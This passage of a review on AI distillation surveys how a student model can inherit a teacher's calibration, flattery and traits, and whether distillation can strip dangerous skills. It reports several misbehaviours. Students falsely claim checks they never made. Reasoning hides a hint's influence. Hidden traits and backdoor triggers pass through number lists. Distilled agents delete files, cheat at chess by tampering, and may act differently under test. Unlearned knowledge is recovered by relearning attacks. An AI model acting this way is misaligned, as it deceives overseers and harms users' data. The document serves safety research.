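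A well-calibrated teacher doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student, because the teacher's confidence reflects its own chance of being right, not the student's. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that standard distillation makes a student's outputs less varied than they should be, while students from separate training runs still differ substantially from each other. So even if a student gives the same answer every time, that answer may be unreliable.

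On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, but the student can still pick up unjustified confidence from the teacher. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The solution can make the teacher nearly certain, and the student learns to express the same certainty without having the solution.

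Their correction keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the stated confidence. The student attempts each training question $K$ times, and its target confidence is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

where $R$ is 1 if attempt $a_k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Eight attempts were enough. The results for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters were as follows.

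| Task and training | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before | 89.7% | 31.0% | 0.587 |
| Science, on-policy distillation | 97.2% | 49.1% | 0.486 |
| Science, corrected | 38.2% | 50.0% | 0.266 |
| Tool use, before | 97.1% | 64.7% | 0.324 |
| Tool use, on-policy distillation | 99.6% | 67.6% | 0.321 |
| Tool use, corrected | 69.9% | 70.6% | 0.228 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation raised stated confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them shrank in every setting that Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce report. They nonetheless write that this kind of distillation makes overconfidence worse. It did clearer damage to the usefulness of the confidence figures. On tool use, the chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the student was almost always nearly certain. That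 measure fell in one of the other three combinations of model and task and rose in two.

The correction helped without reducing accuracy much in any setting, but it didn't produce good calibration. On tool use, average confidence came within a point of accuracy, but the calibration error was still 0.228. On science questions, the student became underconfident.

A large teacher and a separate small student should have a similar problem, but this experiment doesn't test that case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as "largely untested". It predicts that the gap will grow over long tasks, because the student's small errors lead it into situations the teacher would rarely encounter.

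### Admitting ignorance

Distilled reasoning models rarely decline questions they can't answer from memory. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested them on events after their training data ended, and they declined only 8.15% of the questions. Their teachers may have the same problem, since the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline, even when a question has no answer.

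Students are much better at declining when they can see from the text that the answer is missing. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. With guidance from a strong and a weak teacher, a Qwen3 student correctly declined 71.6% of the unanswerable questions and a Llama student 73.0%, both better than the strong teacher. The teacher's behaviour is a suitable target here because the teacher and student get the same information from the passage. A student could therefore do well on this kind of test and still bluff when it answers from memory.

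In a fairly simple experiment, a developer could distil one teacher into students of different sizes, find out which facts each student knew beforehand, and compare copied with relabelled answers. No published study seems to do this with a modern teacher and also report needless refusals.

### Flattery

Students can learn sycophancy from other models, even when the training data has nothing to do with it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied preference training, in which the student learns to favour one model's answers over another's. Across 15 students, sycophancy correlated with

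$$\ln\frac{s_{\text{preferred}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

where the top figure is how often the model behind the preferred answers is sycophantic, and the bottom figure is the same for the model behind the rejected ones. If the rates are 40% and 10%, the value is about 1.4; if they are equal, it is zero. What matters is therefore how much more sycophantic the preferred model is than the rejected one, so a developer who checks only the preferred model could miss the risk.

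This doesn't show that a teacher's resistance to flattery transfers equally well, and published measurements of that seem to be lacking. Resistance also depends partly on knowledge. If a user insists that the capital of the Toledo District is Belmopan, a teacher that reliably gets the answer right should keep disagreeing. A student that can only guess should take the user's claim seriously or suggest looking it up. If it copies the teacher's firmness, it will stick to its answers even when they are wrong.

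### Reports of reasoning and work

A distilled model's written reasoning can strongly affect its answer and still omit the real reason for it. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary chat models and for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

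Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen answer. The smaller distilled models sometimes switched to the hinted answer, with reasoning that gradually led to it but never mentioned the hint. A reader would see a plausible argument and miss the hint's influence. They didn't test R1 itself, so the students may have inherited this fault from R1 or acquired it in training.

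A student model can give more accurate answers while its reasoning becomes less reliable. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined one student before and after it was trained on medical reasoning. It answered more questions correctly after training, but the individual steps in its reasoning were less factually reliable, and its expressions of doubt didn't reflect the change. A model can also express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a distilled Qwen model settled on one musician as the founder of a jazz group, noted that it was "not entirely confident", and then stated as fact that the founder was someone else.

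Students can be more candid than their teachers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that students admitted to a hidden behaviour more often than the teachers they had learned it from.

The knowledge-gap problem also affects reports of completed work. A teacher with a search engine may truthfully write "I checked the official documentation". A student that learns from this text but has no search engine may falsely write the same sentence. Deleting such sentences from the training data would help only with claims about tools the student lacks. A student that has the tools can still learn to report a check without making it, so a developer has to compare its reports with logs of what it did. Published studies don't seem to have measured how often distilled models report checks they didn't make.

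## Traits that pass to the student unseen

Developers normally filter harmful content out of the teacher's text before training a student on it, but some traits pass to the student anyway. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

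### The number experiments

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
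4. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal.

A student trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers a particular animal often names the same animal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Qwen model in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. The student's preference for owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, and its preference for whales from 0.6% to 48.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Students trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to be malicious gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, while the original model gave none.

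Several controls rule out simple explanations. Training on numbers alone doesn't cause the preference, since students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction don't develop it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues destroyed the effect by shuffling the numbers within the answers. They also found that the preference for owls passed between models that shared a base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If certain numbers meant "owl", any capable model should have been able to learn the preference from them.

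Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect in a small image network, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes formally. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers train it on digits using only the first ten. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times. Their students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although their training included no digits or labels.

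### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that this should happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights and take small steps. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights and $\Delta$ the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output used for distillation. The argument below partly follows Zhang and Chen's restatement in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

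1. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$.
2. The student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by $\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$.
3. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is
$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \,\| J\Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$
so the student can't move away from the teacher.
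4. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on a loss $L$ that is low when a model has the trait. Then $\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L$, and the student's own trait loss changes by
$$\nabla L \cdot \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \| J\Delta \|^2 \le 0$$

To first order, then, the step can't make the student less like the teacher in this trait, whatever inputs the developer chose. The trait gets stronger unless $J\Delta$ is zero, which means the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs.

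In an invented example, a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$. The trait is a high $u$, and the output used for distillation is $u + v$. Training raises the teacher's $u$, and therefore its output, by 0.1. Training a student from the same base to match that output raises both of its weights a little, which gives it some of the trait. A student from a different base might compute its output as $v - u$. Training it to raise that output would increase $v$ and lower $u$, so it would lose some of the trait.

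The proof covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates continued to favour the trait on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the training and trait gradients. When they removed the part of each update that favoured the trait, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Updates that favour the trait very slightly can therefore pass it on if they continue over many steps.

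Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens when the teacher has moved too far from the starting point, or when its outputs reveal too little of how it changed. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on its outputs for digits. With small convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion transferred. With a simpler, narrow network, the student made the error about 41% as often as the teacher.

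The theorem also applies to good traits, so a student with the same base model as a careful teacher might pick up some caution from unrelated data. The losses of refusal that Budathoki and colleagues measured are consistent with this, because their teachers were larger than their students and so couldn't have started with the same weights.

### Steering vectors

The theorem doesn't explain how lists of numbers can change something as specific as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single steering vector, a direction in the activations that researchers can use to change behaviour, as they did with the refusal direction.

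Researchers instructed a teacher model to love an animal and computed the average change this made to its activations. As the student trained on numbers the teacher wrote, its own activations shifted in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for the animal. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

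This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the animal's direction to Qwen's activations never made Qwen name that animal, and students picked up none of those four preferences. Students can learn even a random direction from a teacher, but it has no recognisable effect on their behaviour.

Adding a direction to a model's activations changes its text about animals in ways any reader can understand, and also slightly changes the numbers it generates in ways specific to that model. A copy of the model can recover the direction from the numbers, but a different model can't. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether each model's direction helped it predict the other's text. Directions from OLMo, a family of open models, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They tested only prediction and didn't train any students across models.

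### Teachers with weakened refusal

In the experiment with weakened refusals described earlier, König and colleagues also tried milder weakening, and the two model families responded differently.

| Weakening | Llama 2: teacher → student | Qwen2.5: teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% → 2% | 4% → 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% → 1% | 23% → 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% → 5% | 59% → 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% → 25% | 83% → 41% |
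| 0.25 | 97% → 33% | 92% → 60% |

Measured by attack success rate, the Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student became less safe almost from the start. A safe student therefore doesn't prove that its teacher was safe.

The training data was ordinary prose, and a teacher with weakened refusal may sound more eager or less careful even when it answers a harmless question. Some of the transfer could be imitation of that tone. König and colleagues didn't train students on teachers steered in random directions, so they can't rule out that any disturbance of the teacher would have done similar damage.

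### Agents that delete files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more practical harm. They trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deleting an account or file was the right choice. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "remove", "clean" and "discard", and trained students on the rest.

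The students faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", where they could delete something or choose a milder step. In a second test, they could look up information before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated environment. One control student learned from a teacher trained on unrelated tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format but with reversible actions.

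| Model | Destructive choice in a one-step plan | Destructive first action when it can investigate | Episodes that end in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the one-step test, nearly half of the increase also appeared in a control. The teachers' plans were short and committed immediately to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes chose to delete something. When the agents could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the original model on their first action, but the student of the deleting teacher did not.

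The students mostly obeyed explicit bans on deletion and did about as well as the original model on tests of general ability. A developer who checked only those things would probably have found nothing wrong.

A second model, instructed to flag any hint of disposal, removed only one of 1,200 plans, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The first filter may itself pass on information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the remaining plans covered an unusual selection of tasks, even though each plan looked safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the trait still passed.

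### Hidden triggers and cheating

A backdoored model is harder to catch because it behaves normally until a trigger appears. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively mainly after a trigger phrase, but its students did not inherit this behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) did pass a harmless stand-in for a backdoor to students. Their teachers answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students trained only on number sequences, but answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of the others. The rate was nearly as high for names that the teachers hadn't seen in training.

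The students only partly inherited the backdoor. The teachers used French on 95.5% of the prompts with female names, while the three students did so on 15.0% to 38.8%. Dubiński and colleagues also chose the data and training method to strengthen the effect, so these figures don't estimate how often such inheritance would happen by accident. But a safety test without female names would have shown nothing unusual in any of the students, and if the hidden behaviour had been sabotage, a rate of one in four would still be serious.

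The same team steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers it generated cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%, which rules out general damage from steering as the cause. The sample is small, with 64 games for each of three students, but all three cheated or tried to in at least half of their games.

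They found that some skills pass this way too, which makes it harder to withhold a dangerous skill from a student.

### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Most direct tests find that the effect disappears between unrelated models. Liu and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers in three model families. For each student, they selected the quarter of each teacher's numbers most strongly linked to the trait, as measured by the student's own probabilities. This selection should have helped the trait transfer. The table gives the preference for owls, then the rate of malicious answers.

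| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 0.4% | 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Llama | 1.0% / 0.4% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 1.5% / 0.4% |
| Gemma | 2.1% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 29.3% / 8.2% |

Dubiński and colleagues also failed to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron, although Nemotron could learn it from direct training.

Dang and colleagues report the main exception. Qwen students of the deleting Llama teacher chose destructive actions in 25.5% of one-step plans on average, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. But the rates for the three training runs were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student was safer than the original model. The Qwen experiment also had no control, and in the Llama experiment, training on an unrelated teacher's plans alone raised the rate by 15.2 points, more than the 9.3-point rise in Qwen.

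A second cross-family result looks stronger. The Llama teacher learned to use one particular command first when fixing file permissions. Its Qwen student did the same on 45% of tasks, and the original Qwen model did so on none. This test had only 20 tasks and again no Qwen control. A plan without any permission command counted as a zero, so a student that had merely learned to write short plans containing commands could have scored higher.

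The conflict may also come from using one name for two processes. Traits carried by faint patterns peculiar to one model seem to pass only when the teacher and student share a base model, while traits carried by information that another model could read, such as a plan's style or which tasks survive a filter, don't seem to need a shared base. Agents' plans contain much more of this readable information than lists of numbers do, so a different base should protect a student from the patterns in the numbers but not from everything a filter misses.

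It isn't always obvious which models are related. Dang and colleagues found transfer from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, but Meta made the smaller model partly by pruning the larger one. Many commercial students are much smaller than their teachers and have separate weights. Others share a base with the teacher, as when a developer uses distillation to combine several specialised versions of one model or to restore behaviour that later training damaged.

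### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In their Qwen experiments, it was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found that traits passed only under low-rank training, and not with plain gradient descent, which lacks the per-weight adjustment that most developers use. "Artefact" is too strong as a general description, because the small image networks passed on their traits when all their weights were trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the original GPT results don't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA.

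The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. This dependence makes accidental transfer less likely but also easier to miss, because a developer who tests the student under a different system prompt from the one used in training may see no trace of the trait.

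A tester can also miss what a student has inherited by checking only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose after training. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's answer still came first far more often than the one case in 30 expected by chance. A safety test should therefore cover behaviour related to a suspected fault as well as the fault itself.

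### Defences

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's is the simplest defence and has the most evidence behind it. The developer needs a record of both models' lineage to know that their bases differ. Using a different base also rules out methods that save compute by starting from the teacher's own weights, and it would block any good traits that pass the same way as bad ones.

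The teacher's owner can also audit the teacher before it generates any data. A trait such as a habit of deleting files is much easier to see in the teacher's behaviour than in its filtered text, and if a fault is found later, the owner may have to regenerate the data and retrain the student. But an audit can find only what it tests for. The French-speaking teachers would have passed any audit that included no female names, and a teacher that recognises tests might pass by behaving differently during them.

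If the developer knows which trait to worry about, it can restrain that trait during training. Liu and colleagues add a penalty whenever the student moves too far along the trait's direction. This cut malicious answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the number task, though in Llama it lowered that accuracy by about four points. Weaker restraints can fail. Liminal training keeps the student close to its original outputs early on, then loosens that constraint. It worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's image networks it lowered the accuracy students acquired only from 55% to 49%.

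For unknown traits, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method called STIFLE. The developer has one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the copies' weights and $S$ the matrix of how those changes vary and covary between datasets. The estimated trait direction is

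$$\hat u \propto S^{-1} \bar\Delta$$

Dividing the average weight change along each direction by its variance favours directions where the change is nearly the same every time. Suppose that across three datasets the weights move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 along an unrelated direction for a useful skill. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the plain average points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and 6, so the division gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, and the resulting estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

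The developer then exaggerates the model's movement along this direction to see how its behaviour changes. In Egan and colleagues' tests, models altered this way began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering unrelated questions. Removing the right amount of the direction from a student eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance on its task.

The mathematical guarantee depends on three assumptions:

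- The teacher passes on the trait in every dataset, and much more consistently than any skill.
- The student doesn't need the trait for the tasks, so the strength of the trait doesn't rise and fall with a skill.
- The datasets vary enough for their task-specific effects to cancel out.

Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which breaks the first assumption is mostly harmless because the student won't reliably inherit it. That is too optimistic for rare but serious behaviour, since an agent that destroys data only in certain situations is still dangerous. They have so far tested STIFLE only on animal preferences, in one Qwen model with one LoRA rank, and not on backdoors.

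Another difficulty for a developer who wants the student to inherit safety is that the method always returns some direction and doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones. In the experiments, the teacher differed from the student only in its love of an animal. A real teacher will differ in many consistent ways, and one of them may be its caution about harmful requests. A developer who removed the direction without first finding out what it did could remove the safe behaviour the student was meant to inherit.

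### Filters and access in a licence

A licence that requires the owner to filter the teacher's text protects the student from visible harmful examples, but finding nothing harmful in the text doesn't prove that the student has inherited only what the parties intended. Comparing the student with a control student, like the one that isolates inherited refusals, gives better evidence because it can reveal a trait that nobody can find in the text. The control student must be trained on answers from a version of the teacher without the suspect training, and the owner can usually supply those answers more easily than anyone else.

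Access to the teacher's probabilities makes a licence valuable, but it can also make hidden transfer stronger. Dubiński and colleagues passed on their backdoor with 90,000 examples when students learned from these probabilities. With text alone they used 4.5 million examples, 50 times as many, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The theorem suggests this is because probabilities reveal more of the change in the teacher's weights than a single sampled token does.

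Withholding the teacher's probabilities would be a poor general solution, because training on them is more efficient and enough text can carry the same traits anyway. A contract could instead set stricter conditions for greater access. A buyer that trains a student from a different base on the teacher's text might need only the owner's ordinary test results. A buyer that wants the full probabilities for a student with the same base should also get an audit of the exact teacher version before that version generates any data, and notice of any fault the owner later finds in it.

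## Keeping dangerous capabilities out of the student

Distillation can also make a student safer than its teacher by leaving out dangerous knowledge. A student that never learned how to grow a dangerous pathogen can't explain it, however a user phrases the request, and later training can't weaken this protection as easily as it weakens refusals. Proposals for licensed distillation would withhold sensitive biological and cyber skills for this reason. The protection depends on the student actually lacking the knowledge, but a model that has the knowledge and declines to share it can give the same responses.

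### Declining and not knowing

Developers who want to remove knowledge from a finished model usually try unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Most methods leave the knowledge in the model and only stop it from appearing in the outputs. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% after a relearning attack, in which someone fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back. Some attacks don't change the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one that altered only an unlearned model's activations and raised its score on a test of hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

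*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) is a study of which tests can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of those people. One comparison model had never learned about the 48. Another went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so those layers still held the facts. Both comparison models rarely named the right city, and at about the same rate. Tests of their activations distinguished them, and so did a relearning test, which retrained each model on half of the 48 people and measured its improvement on the other half.

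Kaleem then applied these tests to two common unlearning methods. NPO trains a model not to give the answers it is meant to forget, and RMU pushes the model's activations on the subject to be forgotten in a random direction. The table gives results for the larger model, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 matches the never-taught model and 1 matches a reference model that has the facts.

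| Model | Facts readable from activations | Improvement in the relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with lower layers frozen | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

The models treated with NPO and RMU relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them, although a developer who looked only at the activations would have concluded that the facts were gone.

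The unlearned models also suppressed the right answer. The Qwen3 model that was never taught the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4, while the models with frozen layers gave it about −70. Never having learned where someone was born wouldn't lower the probability of the true city in particular. This check uses only output probabilities, but it requires comparison with a matching model that never learned the facts, which developers rarely have.

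Single facts are easier to keep out of a student than skills. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", points out that a model can keep skills it derived from data, such as ways of reasoning, after it stops repeating the data itself.

### Suppressing a skill before distilling

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student distilled from a model with suppressed knowledge can come close to lacking that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until almost no difference remained. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the English-only model learned it slowly. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only on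 the English-only model's probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher.

In practice a developer doesn't have a perfectly ignorant teacher, so Lee and colleagues made an approximate one:

1. They took a model with both wanted and unwanted skills and suppressed the unwanted one with a standard unlearning method. The most successful method trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted subject. It needed only 100 updates for Korean.
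2. They created a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. They trained the student to match the suppressed teacher's probabilities, using forward KL on unlabelled text from the original training data.
4. They attacked the student by fine-tuning it on the unwanted subject for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result.

The students relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. The result depended on the unlearning step. In an arithmetic experiment, the best method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%. RMU left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student was less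 resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model, and with both at 1 it is a fresh random one. More damage made relearning harder and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

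This is a lot of work to remove one skill, but a developer who already planned to distil into a fresh student would need to add little more than the unlearning step.

The only realistic test used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and a benchmark of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The method made relearning harder in every configuration, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers had to keep the damage light, with $\alpha = 0.25$, because at 0.35 the MMLU score recovered to only 37%, from an original 55%, and at 0.6 it stayed at 25%, the score for guessing.

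Lee and colleagues blame too little training, which is plausible because they distilled on 300 million tokens, while Google trained Gemma on 2 trillion. In the smaller experiments, repairing a model at $\alpha = 0.6$ took about 20–35% of the original training data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

No larger test of the full method seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest work, *DUET* (2026), distils from a teacher instructed to act ignorant. When a user told this teacher to ignore its instructions, its score on questions about Harry Potter rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's score. The student's score stayed low. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

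Researchers disagree about whether robust unlearning needs this much compute. One of Lee's team writes in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that networks don't store capabilities in separate pieces, and suspects that no low-compute method will ever remove one robustly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports a method that resists relearning without distillation. It changes the less prominent directions in the model's activations, which later fine-tuning mostly doesn't affect. If that result holds against other attacks, an owner could remove dangerous capabilities from a teacher and its students with much less compute.

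### What the student's base model already knows

Most of the students described so far, including DeepSeek's, started from pre-trained models. Such a student's knowledge of pathogens probably depends more on its pre-training than on what the teacher's outputs leave out.

Lee and colleagues distilled an ideal teacher that had no knowledge of Korean into a bilingual model. The student matched the teacher almost perfectly, but still had Korean in its weights. Distilling from a cleaned teacher into a base model that already has the dangerous knowledge would likewise produce a student that only seems to lack it.

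Filtering the base model's pre-training data is the more direct solution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, and another version sent some of them to a classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated ability. This weakens one argument for unlearning before distillation, that filtering a whole corpus is impractical, but filtering doesn't help a developer whose base model is already trained.

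### Filtering topics from the transfer data

A developer can also remove sensitive prompts and answers from the data that passes from teacher to student. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the student can still learn the dangerous skill from the remaining data.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that a student can gain dangerous capabilities from answers to harmless questions. They asked frontier models harmless questions in fields close to hazardous chemistry and fine-tuned open models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Stronger teachers and more data increased the effect. A topic filter would presumably have passed most of this data, since the frontier models' own safeguards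 did.

The open models may have learned much of the chemistry before they were trained on the answers, and then learned from the answers how to use it. If so, a student whose base model was never trained on the subject would gain less. Repeating the experiment on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with biology instead of chemistry, would help settle this.

Logit distillation adds another way for dangerous knowledge to reach the student. Suppose a harmless sentence names the usual reagent for some reaction, and the teacher gives that reagent a probability of 0.8 and a dangerous substitute 0.15. A text filter would pass the sentence, but a student trained on the probabilities would learn about the substitute.

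Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) measured this kind of leak in small networks in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. A teacher memorised random labels for a set of points, so there was no pattern to learn. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points labelled about half of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30% for a student trained only on the labels. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, students sometimes recovered all the held-out answers. The leak was stronger at high temperatures.

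High temperatures might also expose what an unlearned teacher avoids. At temperature 1, the student can't distinguish an answer with a log-probability of −70 from any other very unlikely answer. At temperature 20, a log-probability gap of 20 between the avoided answer and its alternatives shrinks to 1, so the avoided answer stands out as about a third as likely as the alternatives. Nobody seems to have tested whether students can learn from this difference.

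If the teacher and student share a base model, skills can pass from teacher to student even through unrelated data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that knowledge of a benchmark can pass through lists of numbers.

### Granting access only to defined capabilities

A licence could instead list what the buyer may distil, such as customer service or translation, and the owner would reject all other prompts. An allowed list is safer than a blocked list because nobody has to anticipate every dangerous subject. It protects less when the permitted subjects are close to dangerous ones. Customer service answers should reveal little about nerve agents, but a licence for general chemistry would permit much the same questions as Kaunismaa and colleagues asked.

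The licence also doesn't make the student narrow, because the student keeps whatever its base model knew. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tries to remove everything outside a chosen field. The resulting models lost harmless skills along with harmful ones, and fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%. A model trained from random weights on only the chosen field never learned to write. A student trained from scratch therefore needs broad training data, even for a narrow job.

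Distillation may not be the best way to make a narrow model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) compared it with pruning, which removes neurons from a general network, on the task of recognising only even digits. For the same amount of data, pruning produced a smaller network than distillation. This was a toy problem, and pruning requires the teacher's weights, which few owners would hand over.

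### Whether dangerous skill separates from general skill

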